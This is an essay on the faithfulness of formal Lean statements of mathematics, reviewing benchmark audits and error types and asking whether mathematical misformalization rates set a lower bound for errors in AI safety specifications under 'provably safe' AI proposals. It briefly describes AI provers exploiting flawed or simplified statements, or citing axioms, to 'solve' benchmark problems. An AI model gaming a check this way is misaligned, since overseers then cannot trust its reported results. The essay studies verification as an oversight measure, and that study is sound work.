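# Mathematics as a best case for faithful formal specification

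## What it means for a formal specification to be faithful

A formal specification states what must hold, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers write formal specifications for chips and aircraft controllers, and mathematicians write them so that a computer can check a proof. Some AI researchers want to write them for AI systems, so that a developer could prove, before switching a system on, that it will stay within stated bounds.

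A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author meant before putting it into the formal language. A computer cannot check this in the same way it checks whether a proof is valid, because the author's intent was never in the formal language. Mathematics ought to be the easy case, since mathematical intent is unusually precise. It is therefore sensible to look at how well people formalize mathematics before asking how well they will formalize a word like "harm".

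### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Mathlib is its main mathematical library. Someone stating a theorem about polynomials in Lean uses Mathlib's definition of them, along with whatever conventions its writers chose. A theorem has a statement and a proof, and an author who has no proof yet writes the placeholder `sorry` instead. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and a short list of axioms, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

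This arrangement has become useful in research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, hosted by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open research problems. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the Lean version of the proof used the statement already in that collection, with only technical adaptations. A mathematician who trusts the kernel still has to read the statement, but doesn't need to referee the proof line by line.

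Someone has to read the formal statement because acceptance by the kernel establishes only that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems, calls the kernel the "trust boundary" of the whole process. The translation from prose into Lean happens before that boundary, so the kernel does not check it. It can therefore accept a flawless proof of a misformalization, which is a statement that fails to capture what its author intended.

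An example from *Formal Conjectures* shows how this happens. A contributor needed to define the property "all coefficients of the polynomial *f* are odd" and wrote the first of these two lines. The second line corrects it.

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In words, the first line requires the coefficient of *x*ⁱ in *f* to be odd for every natural number *i*. Although this looks right, no polynomial satisfies it. Mathlib's `coeff` function returns a value for every natural number *i*, and above the polynomial's degree that value is 0, which is even. For example, the contributor meant *f* = 1 + 3*x* + 5*x*² to qualify, but it fails because `coeff` returns 0 for *i* = 3. The repaired line checks coefficients only up to the degree, so this polynomial passes.

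Under the faulty definition, the conjecture "every polynomial with all coefficients odd has property *P*" would be vacuously true for any *P*, because no polynomial meets the condition. The kernel would accept a proof of a couple of lines, but nobody would have learned anything about polynomials with odd coefficients. The conjecture "some polynomial with all coefficients odd has property *P*" would be false for any *P*, and just as uninformative.

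A specification is too strong if it excludes something its author meant to admit, as the faulty definition does, and too weak if it admits something its author meant to exclude. Which error matters depends on how the definition is used. When a definition that is too strong serves as the condition of a theorem, the theorem as a whole claims too little. Similarly, if a rule forbade an AI system to do anything harmful, but the definition of "harmful" covered nothing, any action would satisfy the rule.

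Lean's arithmetic has other traps. A function in Lean has to return a value of the declared type for every input, and the natural numbers contain no −1, so Lean's designers made subtraction on natural numbers stop at zero, which gives 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is then false, since (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. Division by zero also returns 0, so one can prove that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, namely *x* = 0. Results also depend on the type. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example 1 / 2 * 2, which equals 1 on the rational numbers and 0 on the natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0. These conventions are deliberate and documented, but people miss them because the Lean text looks exactly like what a mathematician would write on paper.

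Faithfulness is separate from truth. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook whose Lean version drops the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The result holds without that assumption, given the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, although they describe the assumption as necessary. The Lean version is therefore a true theorem, more general than Axler's, but it is not the exercise he set.

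### Where an error can enter

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations by the state of the informal statement from which the formalizer worked.

A translation error occurs when the informal statement is correct and explicit but the formal version departs from it. Examples include the odd coefficients and a misplaced bracket in the Lean version of a problem of Paul Erdős, which turned a question about the limiting size of a ratio into one about a different expression. Most of the faults the project has repaired are translation errors.

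An underspecification error occurs when an accurate informal statement leaves a condition or convention unsaid, and the formal version fills the gap wrongly or not at all. One problem on Ben Green's list is, roughly, whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, must contain a pair of numbers, one from each set, whose sum is composite. Green meant this for sufficiently large *N*, as any number theorist would assume. The Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards, and it is false at *N* = 1, because both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

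In a source error, the informal statement differs from what its author intended. Erdős Problem 728 asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* and *b* each larger than *εn* and *a* + *b* larger than *n* + *C* log *n*. As stated in the source, the problem is trivial, because for any *ε* below 1 and any large enough *n*, setting *a* = *b* = *n* makes both products *n*!*n*!. The interesting question also needs an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which the source omitted. A simpler case, from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, is a problem whose stated solution to *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* has two letters swapped. The printed formula yields *x* = 2, *y* = 5, which gives 28 on the left side and 40 on the right.

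A Lean expert can often repair a translation error by comparing the formal statement with the written one, without special knowledge of the subject. Repairing a source error requires knowing what Erdős intended, and the written text is no help because it is itself wrong. The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. One Erdős problem had "subgraph" where it needed "induced subgraph" (a subgraph that keeps every edge between its chosen vertices). *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an unstated convention but grants that it could count as a source error, since Erdős's own 1993 paper had the word "induced".

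Trying to formalize a statement sometimes improves the informal version. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values free of a certain kind of repeated factor. After several attempts to write it in Lean, the informal problem gained a list of conditions that nobody had spelled out before. Perhaps nobody had fully decided what the question was until they had to formalize it, in which case the conditions don't simply recover what Erdős meant.

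### Provable safety for AI

The current proposal to prove AI systems safe comes from two papers. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, start from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A complete checker for one proof language, Metamath, takes 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people would need to trust only the checker. Programs that come with such proofs are called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's work in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware that runs powerful AI, and the laboratories and machines that such AI might misuse, to block any action that lacks the required proof.

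Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, but in 2023 they considered generating the code and the proof to be the hard steps. They put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" because they thought many easier and better-specified problems were worth solving first.

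*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach the three-part structure that most later discussion uses. A world model describes mathematically the AI system's environment and how the system affects it. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the roads, the weather and the other drivers, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model is included because people mostly care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only relate the system's outputs to its inputs, and cannot check whether those outputs would lead to anybody being hurt.

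The resulting guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The formula covers errors in the model but not the chance that the specification is unfaithful. The paper recognises that danger and suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, because a single adequate one is so hard to write.

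The verifier corresponds to Lean's kernel, and the safety specification corresponds to the theorem's statement. In both cases, a flawless proof can prove the wrong statement. Pure mathematics has no real counterpart to the world model, since a theorem about polynomials need not match anything outside mathematics. Mathematics also has few words as loose as "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague predicate, since people sometimes dispute whether anyone was harmed. They note that formal definitions of harm and causation would make "never cause harm to a human" a well-defined specification, but that neither definition is easy to come by.

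The largest change since then has been in what the proponents try to prove. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backs the approach with £59m through a programme that Dalrymple directed from its launch. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, expecting ordinary AI development to supply much of what that team would have built. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. By then ARIA had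 moved the £18m earmarked for the machine-learning work into tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has cancelled a planned second round of funding for computer-controlled physical systems. Dalrymple, now the programme's technical advisor, had earlier named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Tegmark's work has also moved towards software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes the formal specification and an AI system produces verified code to match.

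A firewall is much easier to specify than the absence of harm, so retreating to software makes the problem of faithfulness smaller, though also more conspicuous. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to understand and audit those. Mathematicians still misstate their theorems, even though they have precise intentions and a kernel that rejects every invalid step. People who try to formalize harm, which is harder to state precisely, will probably make such mistakes too.

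## The view that errors in mathematics set a lower bound for safety

Anyone who expects people to misformalize harm can go further and argue that they will do so at least as often as mathematicians misformalize theorems. The strongest form of this argument is as follows.

1. Informal intent is hardly ever more precise than it is in mathematics.
2. Formalizing a safety property takes the same skill as formalizing a theorem, and leaves room for the same slips.
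3. A safety specification also involves vague concepts, contested values and a model of the world, which a theorem mostly does without.
4. So people will get safety specifications wrong at least as often as they get formal mathematics wrong.

Mathematics is an attractive starting point because people have written thousands of formal statements in Lean and others have audited them. Nobody seems to have a comparable stock of formal safety specifications to check.

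No one seems to have published the whole argument. Its premises come from writers on different subjects, some of whom draw quite different conclusions.

### Where the premises come from

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem is short enough to check by eye. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) models AI oversight on this division of labour, in which the kernel checks the proof and the reader checks the statement. The reader needs a definite claim in mind, and mathematicians usually have one. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern sums up a collection of mathematical mistakes by saying that the proofs are usually wrong but the results are usually right. This suggests that mathematicians often know what they want to prove even when they fail to prove it. The evidence is indirect, since the essay is about proofs and not formal statements.

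Outside mathematics, intent can be hard to pin down. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal verification for clients, describes several years spent trying to formalize the PDF file format. PDF has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. But users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. For most of the files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad. The resulting formal specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor any agreed idea of what they should do. Galois has also tried writing specifications with its clients, but when asked about a particular situation, they tend to reply that they have never thought about it.

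In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that mathematical prose is much less precise than people assume, and that no computer program could resolve all its ambiguities. They argue that this task is harder even than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. They also compare OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean version. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* by another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5.

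Neither finding weakens the premise much. The theoretical result concerns the hardest texts that anyone could write, so it does not show how often a competent reader misunderstands an ordinary one. The mismatched lemma is a step inside the proof, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem itself to be correct. The premise is also comparative, so it can hold even if mathematical intent is fairly imprecise, as long as that intent is more precise than what people mean by "harm".

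The evidence that safety work calls for the same skill comes mostly from software. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited the 161 reference specifications in a benchmark for writing verified Lean programs and flagged 80 at least once as having bugs. Of those 80, 48 involved hazards of the Lean language, such as a list lookup that returns a default value when the index is past the end. This is much like the problem of the polynomial coefficients that turn out to be zero. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the English problem description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a similar pattern in work on verifying AI agents' plans, where translations from English into formal languages are mostly well-formed but often have the wrong meaning.

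Ammanamanchi and colleagues apply a lesson from software to mathematics. They cite the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, where engineers needed many rounds of revision before the formal specification matched the behaviour they intended. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the two tasks differ. Someone formalizing a theorem has to preserve the meaning of an existing sentence, while someone specifying software has to infer the intended behaviour from documentation, tests or the code itself, and may write a specification so weak that it passes the verifier without capturing that behaviour. The skills overlap, and the part specific to software seems, if anything, to make the work harder, which fits the lower-bound argument.

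One of the extra difficulties of safety is vague concepts, which turn up even where one might not expect them. In a 2024 discussion under the post *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet that nobody would produce a lock that provably cannot be picked. A supporter of the approach accepted. Other readers then pointed out that they would have to agree on what "pick a lock" means. It presumably includes using a custom device that works in a way no locksmith would think of, but not using a robot arm to take the master key out of somebody's pocket. One reader remarked that any definition would have holes nobody had anticipated, and that finding a good one was a large part of the problem.

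Contested values are a separate difficulty, because they would remain even if every word were clear. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2022 point that developers who could make an AI system do exactly what they wanted would still have to decide whether it should write sexual content or comment on politics, and could reach different decisions. People formalizing a theorem about prime numbers don't have to settle a dispute over what "prime" should mean.

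The need for a world model adds another source of error. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial difficulty in the gap between each and the next.

The closest match to the whole argument comes from a writer who draws on cryptography. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) argues that even "secure" is not a simple concept, because defining it in sufficiently general terms requires an understanding of goals. If someone builds an impregnable fortress and an AI system then talks them out of their own goals with a convincing but wrong argument, it is unclear whether their property rights are still secure. In a 2024 comment on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, the same writer drew on experience with provable security. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure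 and later find that the proof was wrong or used a wrong definition of security, and they needed decades to define what the comment calls "seemingly much simpler concepts". The writer therefore expected proofs of AI safety to be even more error-prone, probably by a large margin.

Replacing cryptography with mathematics in this argument gives the lower-bound argument. Cryptography may well be the better comparison, since its definitions have to hold up against an opponent, but it doesn't have thousands of audited Lean statements, as mathematics does.

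In his reply in the same discussion, Omohundro again preferred to start with easier problems. He wanted to protect voting, banking and communications with rules that provably withstand defined classes of attack. This proposal does not address the argument about harm.

Miranda accepts that translation into Lean is hard but is still hopeful, because checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. On this view, even love could in principle be formalized, and knowing what they want may be the task people cannot hand over to machines. The lower-bound argument rests on a different comparison, between a theorem and a definition of harm, so the two conclusions are compatible.

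### What "lower bound" could mean

On the most modest interpretation, the claim is only that nobody can assume a safety specification is perfectly faithful. A few misformalizations by careful people are enough to support this, and there are already examples among the Erdős problems. The theoretical result of Bastounis and colleagues, if it holds, also rules out a translation program that always gets the meaning right. Few people would dispute the modest claim, and Dalrymple and colleagues effectively grant it when they suggest using several specifications at once. The claim gives a developer a reason to check a specification but doesn't indicate how much to worry about errors in it.

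A much stronger claim is that the error rate measured in mathematics is a minimum for safety. On this view, if auditors found 15 per cent of formal mathematical statements to be unfaithful, at least 15 per cent of safety specifications would be unfaithful too. This claim requires an error rate from a random sample of a well-defined collection, and such rates are rarer than they seem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 4,833 findings from their automated checkers but warn against treating the total as an error rate, because several of the datasets are copies or subsets of one another. The claim also requires that the two groups of formalizers worked under similar conditions. A student who formalizes forty competition problems in a weekend will make more mistakes per statement than an engineer who spends a year on one firewall rule, and the difference would have little to do with whether the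 subject was mathematics or safety.

Auditors of mathematics usually count errors per statement, but a safety specification might have many clauses, all of which have to be right. If a specification has 50 clauses, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being unfaithful, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. So even if safety engineers made far fewer errors per statement than mathematicians, a whole specification could still be more likely to contain an error than a single mathematical statement.

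For provable safety, the most important version of this view is that the residual error rate in mathematics is a minimum for safety. The residual rate is the share of statements still unfaithful after people have done their best to review and test them. The error rate of first drafts matters less, since no sensible developer would rely on a first draft. The right evidence would be an independent audit of statements that had already gone through expert review, tests and attempted proofs. *Formal Conjectures* comes fairly close to providing this. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant field review every contribution, yet an audit of 100 released statements found 14 unfaithful.

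Defenders of this view would also have to show that the best effort at specifying safety is no better than the best effort at specifying mathematics. It could be better, because a company with one critical specification might spend far more on it than volunteers spend on a conjecture. But mathematicians have a large shared library and reviewers who know its conventions. *The Missing Layer* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, concludes that turning human intent into machine-checkable form is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline. A developer might therefore be unable, for now, to buy the kind of review that volunteers give a conjecture in number theory.

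### The argument as a product of three probabilities

A formal statement is faithful if it avoids source errors, underspecification errors and translation errors. One can therefore write the chance of a faithful statement as a product:

P(faithful) = P(source right) × P(gaps filled rightly, given that the source is right) × P(translation right, given both)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the three kinds of error are independent. It leaves out lucky repairs, in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake. For example, Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that wrongly factorised *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and the chatbot silently used the correct factors. If the same thing happens with statements, the product slightly understates the chance that the final statement is faithful.

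The conclusion of the lower-bound argument is that the product for safety is no higher than the product for mathematics. This follows if none of the three factors is higher for safety, but it can also be true when one factor is higher if the others are low enough to make up for it. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Source right | Gaps filled rightly | Translation right | Faithful |
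|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| "Causes no harm" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Simple safety property | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Translation is the lowest factor for mathematics in the table, which is probably realistic. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalizations, more than four-fifths of which were translation errors. These errors are the easiest to repair, so their share of all misformalizations may be smaller.

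With these numbers, the argument works for harm. The chance of an unfaithful specification rises from 15 per cent in mathematics to 44 per cent because people are worse at saying what they mean and at filling the gaps, even though the translator is just as good.

The lower bound fails for the simple property. A comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of a program that must never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the commanded speeds, negative for reverse, the specification is that *v*₁ × *v*₂ is never negative. Misunderstanding is still possible, because the motors might be mounted facing each other, so that equal signs mean opposite directions, or one of them might keep turning after its command has stopped. The first two factors in the table are therefore slightly lower than for mathematics. But the translation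 is one line of arithmetic, and the chance of an error falls to 6 per cent.

The mistake is to infer that two tasks have the same success rate because they need the same skill. A translator does better on an easy text than on a hard one, and some safety properties are much easier to write in a formal language than a research conjecture. If the other two factors stay as they are in the bottom row, the simple property scores higher than mathematics once its translation factor exceeds about 0.90. Defending the lower bound therefore requires the further premise that safety properties are no easier to translate than theorems, which is plainly false for some of them.

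Accounting for errors in the world model could save part of the argument. The formula would gain a fourth factor, the chance that the model is right, which would be 1 for pure mathematics. For the two motors, the combined figure would drop below that of mathematics if the model had more than about a 9 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that mattered. However, the result would then be a bound on how often a proof fails to deliver safety, rather than on how often the specification is unfaithful. The fourth factor would also make little difference for properties such as the absence of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, because such properties depend on hardly anything outside the computer.

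The conclusion is much more robust for harm, since even a perfect translator would only raise the figure from 0.56 to 0.64. The mathematical evidence therefore contributes very little to that conclusion. The low figure comes almost entirely from the two guesses of 0.80, and auditing Lean statements cannot establish whether those guesses are about right.

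## How often formal statements of mathematics are wrong

The 15 per cent error rate for mathematical statements in that calculation is invented, but auditors have measured real rates of 14 to about 40 per cent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each group of auditors counted as an error, so the details of the audits matter at least as much as the overall rates.

All the audited collections are benchmarks for AI systems that write proofs. Unfaithful statements distort the test scores, so people had a reason to look for them. None of the audits covers Mathlib.

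### Competition and textbook problems

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems from mathematics competitions and textbooks, each in English and in Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions of every problem by hand. About 40 per cent of the formal statements contained an error, and 16 were impossible to prove as written. They corrected more than 300 Lean statements in all. That is well over 40 per cent of 488, presumably because they also rewrote some statements to restore the original competition wording.

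In one of the unprovable problems, the task is to prove that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778, given that *r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3. Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers by a more advanced convention than the one taught at school, so (−8)^(1/3) equals 1 instead of −2. As a result, *r* can be about −143.6 in the Lean version, and *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is then negative. The auditors confirmed the fault by proving in Lean that a counterexample exists.

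Most of the faults made a problem easier. Ospanov and colleagues class 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as "excessively simplified". If these groups don't overlap with the 16 unprovable statements, the total is 185, or 38 per cent, close to the overall figure. In one clear example of simplification, a 1983 olympiad problem requires solvers to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and find when equality holds, but the Lean version left out the equality cases.

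Other cases are debatable. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of an equation containing three fractions. The Lean version added the assumption that none of the denominators is zero, and the auditors counted this as a simplification because the contestants had not received it. But a fraction written on paper already implies a non-zero denominator. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so without the assumption a solver has to rule out cases the contestants never had to consider. The original Lean version was therefore arguably more faithful than one without the assumption. So the 40 per cent includes both statements that mean the wrong thing and statements that give the solver a hint.

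The simplifications still made the test easier. Goedel-V2, the strongest AI prover in the study, solved 73 of the 81 excessively simplified problems, but only 55 of them after the auditors restored the intended difficulty.

ProofNet contains 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8 per cent. ProofNet was written for an older version of Lean, and the paper examined two conversions to Lean 4. Those conversions changed very little, so most of the mistakes were probably in the original.

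In each of three rounds, the auditors read every statement, ran an AI prover and studied its proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw the readers had missed, and used software to look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. A single careful reading would presumably have found fewer errors, so part of the difference between any two audits' results may reflect how thoroughly people looked.

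### Automated checks on five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked far more statements by writing programs to look for faults. They ran these programs on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet, with 10,318 entries in total. For each division, for example, a program tries to prove that the denominator cannot be zero and reports a finding if the proof fails. The programs reported 4,833 findings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction on the natural numbers.

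A finding is only a warning, since the statement may rule out the bad case in a way the program cannot detect. For 398 of the findings, the program also produced a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions are contradictory. To see how much such faults matter, the auditors repaired 20 of the affected statements by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the repairs, one solved three and the other solved two.

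The auditors warn that neither total is an error rate, because seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F and a single statement can trigger several warnings. Exactly half of the 398 certified findings concern the use of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing one. This is a serious flaw in a test, but it doesn't show that anyone misstated the mathematics.

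The full version of FormalMath has 141 certified faults in 5,560 statements, or about 2.5 per hundred. That is far below the rates for miniF2F and ProofNet, mainly because the programs that certify faults cannot detect a statement that is true and provable but about the wrong thing. On ProofNet, the programs certified five faults, whereas Poiroux and colleagues found 118 mistaken entries. If the ratio were similar elsewhere, certified faults would be only a small fraction of the total.

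The programs also found faults in the repaired benchmarks. The version of ProofNet that Poiroux and colleagues corrected still had one certified fault, down from five. The two corrected versions of miniF2F each had eight, three of them counterexamples. The other five versions of miniF2F had between 0 and 13, so the corrections to that benchmark did not clearly reduce the kinds of fault that a program can certify. The counterexamples are puzzling, because Ospanov and colleagues report having a formal proof of every corrected statement, and a statement with a proof cannot also have a counterexample. Perhaps the two groups examined different releases.

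### Research problems

The audit in *Formal Conjectures* is the most relevant to the residual error rate, because experts had reviewed the statements before their release. The project's maintainers randomly selected 100 statements from those not marked as open problems and froze them as a fixed test for comparing AI systems. A later audit, which combined contributors' earlier repairs with checks by hand and by language models, found 14 unfaithful statements.

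Seven of the 14 differed in meaning from the intended problems but were still valid and at least as hard. Four were unprovable as stated. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one could be mistaken for a proof of the intended result.

*Formal Conjectures* calls the 14 per cent a lower bound because the audit may have missed some faults. The figure is also subject to sampling error, since it comes from 14 faults in a random sample of 100. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of detectable faults runs from about 8 to 22 per cent.

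The fault rate also depends on the mix of statements in the sample. Only 50 are solved research problems, and seven are textbook results. The other 43 are sanity checks and basic facts about new definitions. Statements of these two kinds tend to be short, and nearly all of those in the collection have proofs. If all 14 faults were among the 57 research and textbook statements, the rate for those would be 25 per cent. The sample contains no open problems, whose formal statements haven't had the scrutiny that comes with writing a proof.

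For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its frequency. A specification that is too strong might make a system useless, but one that is too weak could allow harm. The most relevant measure is therefore probably the share of statements that claim too little. This is 3 per cent in the frozen set and, if one accepts all the auditors' judgements about simplification, about 35 per cent in miniF2F.

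### What kinds of error people make

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have repaired 291 misformalizations across the whole collection and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Level | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading how Lean parses the text, such as a misplaced bracket | Translation | 9 | 3% |
| Overlooking how Lean represents a type or an operation | Translation | 103 | 35% |
| Misstating the informal claim, such as a wrong quantifier or a dropped condition | Translation | 140 | 48% |
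| Missing an unstated convention | Underspecification | 23 | 8% |
| Relying on a source that misreports the problem | Source | 15 | 5% |
| Relying on a source with a mathematical mistake | Source | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291, or 87 per cent. There were 23 underspecification errors and 16 source errors.

The second row includes a problem of Erdős about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces. The formalizer used Mathlib's notion of a partition, but for subgroups Mathlib combines the pieces by taking the subgroup they generate, which can be much larger than their union. The third row includes another Erdős problem, which asks whether a graph with certain properties exists. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices first, so it required a suitable graph on every set of vertices, even a single point.

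The 112 errors in the first two rows depend on the details of Lean and its library. An engineer specifying a controller in a different language would risk different errors, and possibly fewer. But people can drop a condition or misplace a quantifier in any formal language, so the 140 errors in the third row are the most likely to have counterparts in safety work.

The mix of errors only partly supports the lower-bound argument. In 252 cases the informal statement was correct and explicit, and somebody still formalized it wrongly, which supports the premise that formalization is error-prone even when the intent is clear. However, the argument is that people will formalize harm less accurately because they are unsure what they mean and leave important things unsaid, and only 39 of the recorded errors are of that sort.

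If the 14 faults in the frozen set had the same mix as the repaired errors, about 12 would be translation errors and only about two would come from sources or unstated conventions. Those two would be roughly 2 per cent of statements, close to the 3 per cent implied by the invented figures of 0.99 and 0.98 for mathematics. The corresponding figures for harm imply 36 per cent, which these audits cannot test.

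The repaired errors are a biased sample, though. Reviewers and the project's language models compare the formal statement with the written one, which reveals translation errors far more readily than errors in the source. AI provers can expose errors at any level, but mostly when the error makes a statement false or easy. A subtly altered conjecture that is as hard as the intended one could remain in the collection for years.

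Translation errors outnumber the others by 252 to 39, so they would be a minority of all errors only if this bias made contributors more than six times as likely to find and repair them as the others. If contributors were three times as likely, translation errors would still make up about 68 per cent. But the true share of source and underspecification errors is quite possibly two or three times the recorded 13 per cent.

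The 291 repairs also do not give an error rate. Dividing them by the 7,559 statements now in the collection gives 3.8 per cent, but some statements needed several repairs, and nobody knows how many errors remain. If the 14 per cent found in the frozen set held throughout the present collection, more than 1,000 statements would still be unfaithful. This extrapolation is crude because the frozen set dates from an earlier release, but it suggests that the repaired errors could be a small part of the total.

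### Machine translation and its judges

Most recent contributions to *Formal Conjectures* involve AI tools, and people specifying the behaviour of AI systems will surely use such tools too. The measured accuracy of autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, depends heavily on who judges it.

Ospanov and colleagues tested two specialised translators from 2025, Herald and Kimina, on miniF2F. Each had up to 128 attempts per problem. The automated judge used one language model to translate the Lean statement back into English and another to compare the result with the original problem. For the human verdict, Lean experts examined the first attempt that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well-formed. On the 244 problems in the test half of the benchmark, the two methods gave these accuracies:

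| Translator | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Herald | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The automated judge gave the two translators nearly perfect and almost equal scores. The experts' scores for the two differed by 28 points, with Herald wrong on more than a third of the problems. When the auditors restored the problems to their harder competition form, the share of Kimina's translations that the experts judged correct fell to 75.4 per cent, while the automated judge's score stayed at 98.4 per cent.

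The large number of attempts may explain much of this gap. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a language model has more chances to approve a wrong translation when it judges more candidates. Suppose a judge approves each wrong translation with a probability of 3 per cent, independently of the others, and one approval is enough. Given 128 wrong translations of the same problem, it would approve at least one with probability 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98 per cent. So a judge that is quite reliable on a single statement can be nearly useless for picking a faithful one out of a large batch.

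With one attempt per problem, the automated judge instead accepted fewer translations than the experts did. It accepted 49.6 per cent of Herald's and 58.6 per cent of Kimina's, while the experts accepted 55.3 and 88.1 per cent. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct an automated score.

Other automated judges make different mistakes. Poiroux and colleagues built one that uses no language model and approves a translation only if Lean can prove it equivalent to a reference version by a fixed set of methods. On 3,752 translations with human labels, 98 per cent of its approvals were right, but it approved only 48 per cent of the correct translations. A developer could tolerate this, since rejecting good translations mostly wastes effort. The judge is difficult to use for safety because it needs a faithful reference version, and somebody who already had a faithful specification of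 harm would not need to translate one.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well a newer model, GPT-5.2, could detect errors by asking it about six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. The auditors had picked these problems because they were already labelled, so the figures don't measure how common errors are. The model did worst on mistakes in the English problem itself, nearly as badly on mistranslated assumptions and conclusions, and best on definitions that didn't match. A detector like this cannot replace an expert, but it can narrow down what the expert has to read.

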